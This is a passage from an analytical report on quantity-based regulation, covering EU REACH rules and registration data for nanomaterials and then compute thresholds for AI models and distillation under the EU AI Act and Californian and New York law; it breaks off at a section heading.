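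The next ruling concerned a substance evaluation of synthetic amorphous silica, a filler and thickener. ECHA put production at over a million tonnes a year, and more than a hundred companies had registered it. After an evaluation by the Dutch authorities, ECHA asked in 2015 for the particle size, surface area, solubility, dustiness and other properties of every form on sale. It also asked for 90-day inhalation studies in rats on four forms of pyrogenic silica, the type made in a flame. Two were to have the lowest surface area and two the highest, and each pair was to include one form with the fewest hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) on its surface and one with the most.

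The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2017) confirmed that ECHA could request data not listed in any annex during a substance evaluation. But ECHA had to show that there were grounds for thinking the substance posed a risk and that the data would help clarify it. Where exposure was high, as with silica, ECHA needed less evidence of a hazard.

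ECHA relied mainly on an inhalation study in rats that Reuzel and colleagues published in 1991. The companies had the study's tissue slides re-examined and argued that the lung effects were reversible and came from overload. Overload is also the main objection to the titanium dioxide experiments. The Board upheld part of ECHA's decision and annulled the rest. By ECHA's account, the Board held that ECHA could not demand tests just because data on a nanoform were missing, and that it needed specific evidence about the substance.

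Under these rulings, ECHA could demand in a compliance check only what the annexes listed, and they listed nothing about nanoforms. In a substance evaluation it could go further if it had evidence of possible harm, but such evidence was scarce, partly because companies had not had to test their nanoforms. ECHA told its Management Board in December 2017 that it could no longer verify effectively and systematically whether companies had shown that their nanomaterials were safe to use. Earlier that year it had finished revising its guidance on nanomaterials, after receiving more than 2,000 comments, but it thought companies were unlikely to update their dossiers until the law changed.

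### Describing each nanoform

The Commission adopted Regulation 2018/1881 in December 2018, about six months after the last deadline for registering substances that had been on the market before REACH. Companies could follow the new rules early but had to comply from 1 January 2020, which meant updating dossiers they had only recently submitted.

The new definition of a nanoform in Annex VI supplied the term that the Board had found undefined in 2016. A company now has to describe each nanoform by four characteristics, all of which made a difference in the toxicology experiments:

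| What the company reports | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Particle sizes, counted by number, and the share between 1 and 100 nanometres | Finer titanium dioxide did more harm per milligram in rat lungs |
| Surface treatment, with the identity of each chemical used | Coatings made some titanium dioxide powders more harmful and others apparently less |
| Shape, ratio of length to width, crystal structure and assembly (hollow or layered, for example) | Long carbon nanotubes behaved like asbestos in mice, and short ones mostly did not |
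| Specific surface area | Surface area usually predicted lung inflammation better than mass did |

The company also has to describe its measurement methods well enough for someone else to repeat them. The required information includes the crystal structure and surface treatment that ECHA had tried and failed to get for titanium dioxide. In 2023, ECHA was able to send the registrants of titanium dioxide a compliance check on one named set of nanoforms (*Decision on a compliance check*, 2023).

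The list leaves out dissolution rate and clumping, two properties that changed the results of experiments. Companies cover dissolution rate in the Annex VII tests and clumping mainly in the chemical safety report, which they write only at 10 tonnes a year or more.

The requirements for nanoforms apply whether or not the company meant to make one. A manufacturer of an ordinary fine powder has to know its particles well enough to say whether at least half of them are smaller than 100 nanometres, but according to ECHA it does not have to prove in its dossier that it makes no nanoform.

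### Sets of similar nanoforms

A strict reading of these rules would produce a very large number of nanoforms. ECHA ignores variation between batches from the same process, but treats the result of any deliberate change to the process as a different nanoform. A company that sells one powder with 20 coatings therefore has at least 20 nanoforms to report.

The Commission allowed companies to group similar nanoforms into sets, citing workability and proportionality. Companies must state the range of each characteristic within a set. For particle size, ECHA takes the lower limit from the member with the smallest d10 (the size below which a tenth of the particles fall) and the upper limit from the member with the largest d90. Companies must also justify, with data, that differences within those ranges do not affect the assessment of hazard, exposure or risk. They cannot place a nanoform in more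 than one set.

Equal toxicity is therefore not enough to justify a set. If one powder gives off much more dust than the others, workers will breathe in more of it even if it is no more harmful per milligram. ECHA tells the company to split such a set or assign the highest dustiness to all its members.

ECHA does not define "similar" numerically, so companies propose the boundaries and ECHA challenges them. Companies can save money by drawing them widely. If a round of tests cost €100,000, for example, testing 20 nanoforms separately would cost €2 million, while testing them as one group would cost €100,000. But a company that groups all 20 coatings has to explain why none of them changes the toxicity, which is hard to argue without data given the rat experiments with coated titanium dioxide.

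### Information on manufacture and use

The registrant also has to report separately how it makes each nanoform or set of nanoforms and what its customers use it for. If it sells coarse titanium dioxide to paint makers and a nanoform to makers of self-cleaning tiles, the dossier has to distinguish the two. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, where no chemical safety report is due, the shorter exposure information must also cover each nanoform separately.

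A customer might grind a supplier's coarse powder into a nanoform, or create a new nanoform by coating an existing one. The European Commission expects the customer either to tell the supplier, who can then cover the use in the registration, or to cover it in its own chemical safety report.

### Limits on borrowing data from another form

Companies avoid many animal tests by "read-across", which means using a result from one substance to predict the effects of another. They usually justify it by showing that the two have similar molecules. Coarse and nanoscale powders of the same substance always meet this standard because their molecules are identical, but that similarity doesn't show how particle size changes the effects.

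Under the amended Annex XI, similar molecular structure alone no longer justifies read-across between nanoforms of a substance. A company has to describe the nanoform it tested, record the test conditions and explain why the result is relevant to each of the other forms. The same applies when it relies on computer predictions, studies of exposed workers or a combination of weaker evidence. These requirements address Schwirn and colleagues' complaint about the early dossiers.

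Read-across is still possible with a better argument. A company could show that its nanoform dissolves completely before it reaches any organism, as nanoscale zinc oxide did in the algae test. For an insoluble powder, it might test the grade with the most surface area per gram and argue that coarser grades are unlikely to do more harm. A company in a joint registration has to justify applying the shared data to its own nanoforms, or submit separate data.

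The Commission was also wary of predictions from models built for dissolved chemicals. Many of these models use the octanol–water partition coefficient, which measures how a chemical divides between an oily liquid and water. Regulators use it to estimate whether a chemical will stick to soil or build up in living things. But an insoluble particle dissolves in neither liquid, so the coefficient may mean little. Where it does not apply, the company has to consider measuring dispersion stability (how long the particles stay suspended) instead.

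### New rules for the tests

The Commission changed several tests because they could give false reassurance about particles. The main differences are these:

| Test | Usual rule | Rule for nanoforms | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustiness | None | Required, unless the company can exclude exposure to the substance in granular form | 1 tonne |
| Gene mutation | Test in bacteria | Tests in mammalian cells or another recognised method, where the bacterial test is unsuitable | 1 tonne |
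| Short-term poisoning | Test by mouth | Test by inhalation, unless people are unlikely to breathe the nanoform in | 1 tonne |
| Water fleas and algae | Company can skip them if the substance is highly insoluble | Insolubility alone is not a sufficient reason to skip them | 1 tonne |
| Fish and sewage microbes | Company can skip them if the substance is highly insoluble | Insolubility alone is not a sufficient reason to skip them | 10 tonnes |
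| Toxicokinetics (where a substance goes in the body and how long it stays) | Assessment from existing data | The company proposes a study if existing data are insufficient and the nanoform does not dissolve quickly | 10 tonnes |

In the bacterial mutation test, researchers expose bacteria to a chemical and count mutations. Some nanoparticles can't get through the bacterial cell wall, so a negative result may show only that the particles stayed outside.

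Under the amended annexes, a company can't skip an aquatic toxicity test on a nanoform just because it barely dissolves in water. That exemption makes sense for ordinary chemicals, because a fish or water flea will usually take up almost none of a substance that hardly dissolves, and testing it would waste animals and money. But a nanoparticle can stay suspended in water and reach an animal without dissolving. The company can still skip the test for other reasons, for example if the substance is unlikely to cross biological membranes. If a nanoform dissolves slowly, the company also has to consider a longer test, since a short one may end before the effects appear.

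The European Commission wanted laboratories running 28-day or 90-day inhalation studies to examine lung and brain tissue, analyse fluid washed from the lungs, and keep some animals alive for a recovery period. Without a recovery period, a 28-day study could not distinguish temporary irritation from lasting damage.

Insoluble particles also need a different kind of degradation test. An organic chemical may break down into smaller molecules, whereas a mineral particle is more likely to oxidise, change size or lose its coating. From 10 tonnes, a company that tests how an insoluble nanoform degrades has to consider these changes. A powder that looked harmless when coated may not be harmless once the coating is lost.

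Some of the new duties are weaker than they first appear. A company must provide dustiness data, but it only has to "consider" testing how fast a nanoform dissolves in water and in biological and environmental media, so it could decide against doing so. The same wording applies to testing dispersion stability and to assessing toxicokinetics within the 28-day and 90-day studies.

Laboratories were not fully ready either. In 2017 ECHA said that several OECD test guidelines needed changes before they would work for nanomaterials. In 2019, less than two months before the rules took effect, companies complained to ECHA that laboratories could not give them quotes because the guidelines were unfinished.

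### Insolubility as a substitute for evidence of hazard

A company that makes 1 to 10 tonnes of a substance that was on the market before REACH can skip the toxicity tests unless the substance meets a criterion in Annex III. The usual way to apply the criteria is to predict the hazard from the chemical's structure. This fails for nanoforms because a coarse and a fine powder of the same chemical get the same prediction. The European Commission concluded that the available prediction tools could not yet pick out the nanoforms that most needed testing, so it used insolubility instead. It expected most nanomaterials to be forms of these older substances, so the choice affected a large part of the market.

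The Commission changed the criterion that combines widespread use with a predicted hazard. A nanoform now meets the hazard part without any prediction unless it is soluble in biological and environmental media. The results for a company in the lowest band are as follows:

| Use | Soluble nanoform | Insoluble nanoform |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread, such as in paint | All Annex VII tests only if there is a prediction of hazard | All Annex VII tests |
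| Enclosed, such as in a sealed device | Physical and chemical data only | Physical and chemical data only |

The other criterion in Annex III, which covers the most serious predicted hazards, such as cancer, still triggers the tests in all four cases.

Firm C makes two nanoforms of one substance at 0.6 tonnes each. Under the new wording, it has to supply the mutation, poisoning, water-flea and algae tests if the nanoforms are insoluble and go into paint. Before 2020, it could have supplied physical and chemical data alone if nothing suggested that the substance was hazardous.

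Insolubility is a reasonable criterion, because most of the evidence of greater harm per kilogram concerns particles that barely dissolve. But it is crude, since it puts nanoscale titanium dioxide and long carbon nanotubes in the same category despite their very different hazards. Annex III also gives no figure for how much of a nanoform has to dissolve, or how fast, so a slowly dissolving material such as nanosilver is hard to classify.

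Most of the resulting mistakes should be on the side of caution. A company may have to test an insoluble powder that turns out to be harmless. A toxic soluble nanoform can still meet the hazard criterion through an ordinary prediction, because the prediction tools were designed for dissolved chemicals. The condition about use is a bigger weakness. A powder that only a few factories handle may not count as widely used, even though the workers who bag it could breathe in more of it than any consumer.

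### Stating the dose in more than one unit

A new point in Annex I, 0.11.bis, concerns the unit of dose in the chemical safety report. If the report covers nanoforms, the company has to consider which metric is appropriate, justify its choice in the report and summarise the justification in the safety data sheet that goes to customers. The Commission called it "preferable" to present results in several metrics, including mass, and asked companies to show how to convert between them where possible.

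For a single powder, the choice of unit makes no difference to the conclusion. If a company finds the highest safe concentration by testing a nanoform and then measures workers' exposure to the same nanoform, converting both figures from milligrams to square metres multiplies them by the same number. It matters when the test was on another form. Suppose a company has a safe level of 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air from a coarse powder with 7 square metres of surface per gram, and its workers breathe 1 milligram per cubic metre of a nanoform with 50 square metres per gram (invented figures, but close to those for titanium dioxide):

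| Metric | Safe level, from the coarse powder | Workers' exposure to the nanoform | Exposure as a share of the safe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2 mg/m³ | 1 mg/m³ | 50% |
| Particle surface | 140 cm²/m³ | 500 cm²/m³ | 357% |

The workers appear safe when exposure is measured by mass, but they breathe more than three times the safe amount when it is measured by surface area. A company that reports doses only in milligrams could draw the wrong conclusion from sound data, so the rule on dose metrics supports the limits on read-across.

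Mass is worth keeping as well, because most existing studies and legal limits are in milligrams and conversion introduces errors. A set of nanoforms with between 40 and 60 square metres of surface area per gram has no single conversion factor, since 1 milligram could have anywhere from 400 to 600 square centimetres.

The duty only requires a company to consider the metric and explain its choice, so it can still choose mass alone. It applies only to companies that write a chemical safety report, so firm C, at 1.2 tonnes, is exempt. Since 2020 REACH has allowed for the possibility that mass is a poor measure of a nanoform's dose, but companies still use mass alone to work out whether they have to register it.

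### Why the thresholds stayed

Article 6 of REACH sets the one-tonne trigger, Article 12 ties the tonnage bands to the annexes, and Article 14 sets the 10-tonne threshold for the chemical safety report. The European Commission made the 2018 amendments under Article 131, which allows it to amend the annexes but not the articles. The committee of national officials gave a favourable opinion.

This legal division explains only part of the result. The Commission normally has the sole right to propose EU laws, so it could have asked the Parliament and governments for a lower threshold. It had decided against that in 2012, mainly because it believed that nearly all nanomaterials by weight were already above the one-tonne threshold.

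The Commission could also have changed more within the annexes. Article 12 determines which annexes apply at each tonnage, but the annexes list the required tests. The Commission could therefore have moved the 28-day study into Annex VII for nanoforms, which would have required it from 1 tonne instead of 10. It made a smaller change of this kind when it required mammalian-cell tests in the lowest tonnage band in cases where the bacterial test does not work. Of the German agencies' proposals for 1 tonne, it adopted the inhalation test but not the mammalian-cell tests for every nanoform. It could not have adopted their proposal for a safety report without changing Article 14.

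The Commission limited the changes mainly because of cost. After an impact assessment (SWD(2018)474), it concluded that it needed to clarify the duties of companies registering nanomaterials. In the recitals, it promised "proportionate costs" and no harm to innovation or competitiveness, but gave no figures. Several provisions are clearly meant to save money. Companies can group nanoforms into sets, and small producers of soluble nanoforms can avoid toxicity tests. The duty to consider further particle properties that may affect hazard or exposure begins at 10 tonnes, a threshold the Commission again justified by workability and proportionality.

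The amendments also left out polymers. Plastics and similar long-chain materials can exist as nanoforms, but REACH exempts them from registration, and the annexes apply only to substances that companies must register.

The Parliament's 2009 request for a notification of all nanomaterials on the market also went unmet. After a separate assessment of ways to make the market more transparent, the Commission chose an online observatory, which ECHA opened in June 2017 to gather existing information in one place. The Commission considered this the best balance between the cost and what ECHA described as a "(perceived)" lack of information. But the observatory has little information to gather from companies below one tonne, because they have no dossier.

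### One nanoform in a large registration, one on its own

Firm A makes 600 tonnes a year of a coarse powder and 0.4 tonnes of a nanoform. Suppose the substance is an insoluble mineral that was on the market before REACH. Its combined tonnage put it in the 100–1,000 tonne band both before and after the amendments, but the information it owes on the nanoform changed considerably:

| | Before 2020 | Since 2020 |
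|---|---|---|
| Description of the nanoform | None, and ECHA could not demand one in a compliance check | Size distribution, coating, shape and surface area |
| Uses | Reported for the substance as a whole | Reported separately for the nanoform |
| Short-term poisoning | Test by mouth on the coarse powder | Inhalation test on the nanoform, or a justified alternative |
| Water fleas, algae and fish | Company could cite insolubility and skip them | Tests, or a reason other than insolubility alone |
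| 90-day animal study | Coarse powder, without showing that it represented the nanoform | A proposal to test the nanoform, or a scientific case for using the existing study |
| Chemical safety report | Could ignore the nanoform | Has to cover the nanoform and justify the dose metric |

The amendments also changed ECHA's position. If the firm had left out the particle sizes in 2017, it could have relied on the titanium dioxide ruling. Since 2020, leaving them out has been a breach of Annex VI, and ECHA can order the firm to correct its dossier. This power does not guarantee that companies have supplied good data.

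These duties also give firm A most of its incentive to drop the nanoform or move it to another legal entity. Before 2020, keeping the nanoform in the registration cost almost nothing because the firm could leave it undescribed.

Firm B makes 0.9 tonnes a year of one nanoform and nothing else. It did not have to register before 2020 and still does not. It doesn't have to measure its particles for REACH, report its uses or test for dustiness, and Annex III does not apply to it, however insoluble its powder is. ECHA cannot run a compliance check on the firm because it has no dossier.

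The amendments do, however, affect firm B if it wants to grow. At one tonne, a producer of an older substance with no predicted hazard used to have to submit only physical and chemical data. If its nanoform is insoluble and goes into paint, it must now provide all the Annex VII tests, including an inhalation study if people are likely to breathe in the powder. At the invented price of €100,000, growing from 900 to 1,000 kilograms costs €1,000 per additional kilogram in the first year. The Commission gave ECHA the legal means to close the information gap in firm A's dossier, but it left firm B in the quantity gap with a somewhat stronger reason to stay there.

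## What companies registered after 2020 and what registers with lower thresholds show

From 1 January 2020, firm A needed a registration that covered its nanoform, and ECHA could soon count how many companies like it had complied. ECHA could not count companies like firm B, but France can count some of them through a register it opened in 2013 with a much lower threshold. The French declarations are the best available measure of what the one-tonne threshold leaves out.

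### The first year of registrations

By 1 January 2020, ECHA had received 95 submissions covering nanoforms of 36 substances, according to the cosmetics news site CosmeticOBS. That was about an eighth of the roughly 300 substances for which it had expected updated registrations. ECHA warned that any nanomaterial covered by REACH was on the market illegally if it had no valid registration.

Half of the dossiers that did arrive were failing the completeness check, according to an ECHA statement of 24 February carried by the regulatory news service Chemycal (2020). In this check, which comes before any compliance check, ECHA verifies that a new dossier contains everything required. A participant in ECHA's webinar that day recalled its staff saying that about half of the dossiers grouped similar nanoforms into sets, and that many had failed when staff checked the justification for doing so.

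The numbers had improved by November 2020, when the Nanotechnology Industries Association (2020), a trade body, reported that ECHA had 157 dossiers covering 60 substances, and that 140 of the dossiers were complete. The 60 substances were still only a fifth of the 300 ECHA expected. All these counts come from the first year of the new rules, so they measure how quickly companies reacted and don't include nanoforms registered since.

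### What the dossiers left out

*REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025), from Germany's Federal Environment Ministry, summarises the German authorities' review of the first five years of the new rules. The authorities called the rules a good first step but found that many dossiers still lacked required data, often on the identity and properties of the nanoforms, information that the 2018 amendments had made compulsory. *Information requirements for substances in nanoform*, from BAuA, the German agency for workplace safety, also concludes that the rules need further changes.

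The German authorities also found that neither they nor the companies had worked out how to group similar nanoforms. ECHA has commissioned research on this. The OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026) reports that a Polish company, QSARLab, leads a project to develop methods and data for building sets of similar nanoforms.

In mid-2025 ECHA was running compliance checks on registrations that cover nanoforms of titanium dioxide, and a separate substance evaluation of nanoscale zinc oxide was under way. Both materials are well known and sold in large quantities, so these reviews provide little information about how companies have handled less common nanoforms.

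ECHA's overall figures suggest that a full review would take a long time. According to ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026), ECHA made 214 compliance checks in 2025, covering 196 substances of all kinds. Since 2009 it had checked just over 30% of the substances that companies registered before 2019 at 100 tonnes a year or more. ECHA also looked at 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out of a joint submission, and almost all broke the rules. This is a bad sign for small producers, because a company may have to opt out if the joint dossier does not cover its nanoform. ChemLinked does not say how many of the 13 dossiers involved nanoforms.

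### France's 100-gram register

The French register is called R-Nano, and ANSES runs it. The French government's Service Public's *On-line reporting of substances in the nanoparticulate state (R-Nano)* confirms the trigger: anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year must file a declaration by 1 May. The duties differ from those under REACH in several ways:

| | REACH registration | R-Nano declaration |
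|---|---|---|
| Starts at | 1 tonne a year, adding all forms of a substance together | 100 grams a year of each nanoform |
| Who files | Manufacturers, and importers from outside the European market | Manufacturers, distributors to professional users, and importers, including those who buy from other EU countries |
| Which materials | Any nanoform, whether or not the company meant to make one | Only materials that a company deliberately makes at nanoscale |
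| What they report | Description, uses and test data, depending on tonnage | Description, quantity, uses and professional customers |

Firm B would have to declare its 900 kilograms in France, but would not have to test the powder.

The French environment ministry publishes the totals each year. For 2025, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026) records 9,799 declarations. Of these, 1,092 French companies and institutions filed 9,051. Foreign suppliers, who have no duty to declare but may do so to help their French customers, filed the rest. The declarations covered 188 categories of substance and 339,905 tonnes that companies made or imported during 2024. Carbon black and silica made up most of the weight, as they do on the world market, and about 95% of French production.

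Belgium's register also has a threshold of 100 grams. ANSES' *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) names Denmark, Norway and Sweden as the other European countries with registers of nanomaterials.

### How many nanomaterials lie below one tonne

The French ministry groups declarations by the quantity each company made or imported. It leaves out companies that only distribute a material, so the same batch is not counted again as it passes down the supply chain.

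| Quantity made or imported in a year | Share of declarations in 2019 | Share of declarations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 tonne | 37.1% | 27.7% |
| 100 kg to 1 tonne | 24.9% | 23.2% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 17.4% | 20.8% |
| 1 to 10 kg | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| 100 g to 1 kg | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Under 100 g | 2.3% | 2.2% |

In 2025, about 70% of these declarations were between 100 grams and one tonne. The ministry gives the percentages but not the number of declarations behind them. Most French declarants are distributors, so manufacturers and importers may account for anywhere from 1,500 to 4,500 of the 9,051 declarations. That range is a guess, but it shows the likely scale:

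| Assumed declarations by manufacturers and importers | Declarations between 100 g and 1 tonne | Most they could weigh together | Share of the French total by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,050 | 380 tonnes | 0.11% |
| 3,000 | 2,100 | 760 tonnes | 0.22% |
| 4,500 | 3,150 | 1,140 tonnes | 0.34% |

The true weights are lower, because these figures count every declaration at the top of its band. The Commission's claim that over 99.9% of nanomaterials by weight come from production above one tonne therefore looks about right for France. But the Commission's critics were also right that the threshold excludes a large share of the nanomaterials that companies handle.

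The number of nanomaterials that REACH misses is smaller than the number of declarations below one tonne. Suppose a German manufacturer registers five tonnes of a nanoform and sells 500 kilograms to each of ten French companies. All ten count as importers in France and file declarations below one tonne, but the German registration already covers the material. Other small declarations come from companies like firm C, which have to register because their nanoforms of one substance add up to more than a tonne.

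Some materials declared in France, such as polymers, would not need a REACH registration at any tonnage. Polymers make up two of the 15 categories that France lists at more than 100 tonnes a year. The French register also leaves out nanoforms made unintentionally, which REACH covers. The French data therefore show that there are many small-volume nanomaterials, probably more than a thousand company-level cases in France alone, but not how many of them fall outside REACH altogether.

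The data are more useful for comparing thresholds. KemI's proposed 10-kilogram threshold would have covered about 61% of the declarations below one tonne, and the German agencies' 100-kilogram threshold about 32%. In practice, the German threshold would have covered somewhat more, because the agencies wanted companies to add up the quantities of all their nanoforms of a substance.

The share of declarations below one tonne rose from 63% in 2019 to 72% in 2025. Companies may have kept some products below one tonne to avoid the new REACH duties. But the share had already reached 66.5% in the 2020 declarations, which cover 2019, before those duties applied. Companies may also have started selling more specialised products, and the register data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

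### Uses without hazards

R-Nano also has some evidence on whether small-volume nanomaterials stay enclosed, as the Commission believed in 2012. Companies choose from a standard list of processes to describe how customers will use each material. In 2025 the most common entry was spraying outside industrial sites, which made up 22% of entries and which the ministry noted can heavily expose workers and the environment. Closed processes in which exposure is unlikely made up less than 2%.

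These figures cast doubt on the Commission's view but don't refute it. The ministry does not break the uses down by tonnage, so the spraying may involve mainly large-volume materials. Just over half of the entries for product type were pesticides, which a separate EU law covers. Many answers were also vague. Companies chose "other" for 86% of the entries on types of article, and some entered only "not applicable" or a single full stop in the accompanying text box.

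ANSES concluded in 2025 that the register describes substances in detail but gives only a partial picture of their uses and of how workers and people living nearby might be exposed. In 92% of declarations, the company enters its supplier's declaration number instead of describing the material itself, so one manufacturer's mistake can reappear in dozens of other declarations.

The public sees less of the data than the authorities do. Quantities are confidential, so the ministry publishes them only as totals or bands, and companies can ask it to withhold a substance's name. In 2025 it left 37 substances out of its published tables.

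The register's biggest omission is toxicity data. French law allows the authorities to ask declarants for information on hazards and exposure, but they had not done so by January 2026. R-Nano therefore records that a company handles 300 kilograms of a nanoform, but not whether the substance is dangerous. Public health bodies have still used the register to study, for instance, how construction workers are exposed to titanium dioxide.

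### Why so few companies registered

ECHA's estimate was probably too high. It came from the French and Belgian inventories and a Commission catalogue of nanomaterials in cosmetics. Because the inventories start at 100 grams, they include substances that no company handles in quantities of a tonne or more. Some of the missing registrations were therefore never required, because the quantities were below the tonnage threshold. ECHA's estimate also changed, from about 300 in February 2020 to 375 in June and back to 300 in November.

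The definition of a nanomaterial was also in dispute. According to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, Eurocolour, which represents pigment manufacturers, concluded that 50 of the 151 pigments and dyes on ECHA's list did not belong there. It argued that some countries had listed materials that did not meet the EU definition, and that many pigments are soluble. Eurocolour's members had an interest in a shorter list, but ECHA had also cut its own estimate after consulting outside organisations. Removing all 50 from the 300 would leave 250 substances, of which companies had registered only 60.

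The lack of test methods explains why some companies filed poor dossiers better than it explains why others filed none. In 2020 companies were still complaining to ECHA about the lack of agreed guidelines and said that contract laboratories were fully booked. The German authorities were still reporting a lack of standardised methods in 2025. But a company that could not yet supply a test could still file a dossier, because ECHA had published a template for explaining why the test was missing.

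Some companies that should have registered almost certainly had not. In France, a third of the 2020 declarations from manufacturers and importers were above one tonne. Even if manufacturers and importers made only 1,000 declarations that year, about 335 would have been above the threshold in France alone, compared with 157 dossiers from the whole of Europe that November. The comparison is rough, because one dossier can cover many nanoforms and a French company that buys from elsewhere in the EU does not have to register. But the number of dossiers rose by 65% between January and November, which suggests that many companies had missed the deadline.

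The evidence therefore suggests both that the estimate was too high and that many companies were late to register, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, national inspectors would have to check each substance in the inventories and ask every company above one tonne for its registration.

### The revision of REACH

The Commission first promised an overhaul of REACH for 2022, but the EU's entry in the OECD report, which covers the year to June 2025, listed December 2025 as the planned date for a proposal. The Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on it. In January 2026 the French ministry still treated quantities below one tonne as outside REACH, and in February ANSES still described the REACH definition of a nanoform as based on the 2011 recommendation.

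For nanomaterials, the Commission planned to update the definition of "nanoform" and was considering changes to the rules on sets of similar nanoforms and on downstream users' duties. It did not list a lower registration threshold, although this procedure, unlike the one used in 2018, could be used to lower the threshold. The problems the German authorities raised also concerned substances that companies had already registered.

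A new definition could change the number of registered nanoforms even if the threshold stayed the same. The French authorities asked ANSES what would happen to R-Nano if France adopted the Commission's 2022 recommendation. ANSES tested the new wording on declarations that companies had filed before the recommendation came out, so that the recommendation could not have influenced them (*Note d’appui scientifique et technique*, 2026).

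One of the new criteria excludes any powder with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. Solid spheres one micrometre wide have exactly that much. The powder used earlier to show the difference between counting and weighing has about 6.1, so it would remain a nanomaterial. If its large spheres were two micrometres wide instead of one, it would have about 3.0 and would no longer qualify, although 90% of its particles would still be nanoscale. The criterion helps manufacturers of coarse powders that contain a trace of fine dust, but ANSES warned that the measurements are so imprecise that a company near the limit could obtain a result that exempts it.

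ANSES was more worried about the requirement that the particles within a clump be "identifiable", because the recommendation does not say who must be able to identify them or by what method. The grains in silica are hard to tell apart from the clumps they form, so manufacturers could argue that silica no longer qualifies as a nanomaterial. Silica made up 53% of the nanomaterials that France produced in 2024.

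The REACH definition may not change in this way. When the Commission tried to bring the definition in EU food law into line with its recommendation, the European Parliament refused.

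## Small and distilled AI models under training-compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates by quantity, in this case the number of arithmetic operations a company used to train a model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the company normally has to assess the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California and New York have set their thresholds ten times higher. Legislators chose this measure because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. But a small model trained on the outputs of a large one may be more capable than its own training computation would suggest. Whether it crosses a threshold depends on which operations the company must count, and the laws differ on that.

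### What training compute measures

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input text to work out which word probably comes next. During training, the computer predicts each word in a text from the words before it (the forward pass). It then calculates how a small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters accordingly. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

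Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. For every token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. This gives the approximation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

By this formula, a company that trains a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens uses about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. It can also calculate the figure by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts any method if the company judges the result accurate to within 30%.

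*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) put the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at around $100 million. Neither estimate includes salaries or failed experiments.

### How distillation works

In ordinary training, the only right answer is the word that actually comes next in the text. In distillation, a company gets richer answers from a larger model that it or someone else has already trained. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The process has four steps:

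1. A company trains the teacher in the ordinary way.
2. It, or a customer, runs the teacher on a large number of texts or questions and saves the outputs.
3. The company building the student may throw away the outputs it considers poor.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.

The teacher's outputs can be probabilities for the next token or complete texts. After the words "The capital of France is", the teacher might give "Paris" a probability of 90%, "located" 4% and "the" 2%. A student trained to match the whole list gets more information from each token than one trained only on the word "Paris". With complete texts, often called synthetic data, the teacher writes something like worked solutions to maths problems, and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary documents. A company usually needs direct access to the teacher to get the probabilities, but it can get the texts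 by paying for access to any chatbot.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out in a 2025 article written with staff from Google DeepMind that distillation uses compute to train the teacher model, generate its outputs and train the student model. Regulators have typically counted only the compute used to train the student.

### The thresholds in law

The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer then has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

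The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that safeguards make a capable model safe.

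California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators aimed it at catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or to at least $1 billion in damage.

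New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act now uses California's definition of a frontier model and applies to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The earlier New York text covered any model a developer made by distilling a frontier model, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that legislators removed this clause, along with a requirement that the frontier model itself had cost more than $100 million in compute. None of the three laws now has a threshold specifically for distilled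 models.

### What each developer has to count

For the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or style, and the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly available, even if the developer discards some of it. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100.

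The guidelines also exclude compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, evaluate the finished model, or do research that only teaches the developer's staff something. In distillation, the developer counts the compute used to run the parent model but not the compute used to train it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under California's SB 53, a developer counts the compute used for initial training and for any later fine-tuning or modification. On a plain reading, this excludes the compute used to run a teacher model that generates training text for a student. The same should apply in New York, since its definition follows California's.

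### A teacher of 10²⁶ FLOP and a student of 10²⁴

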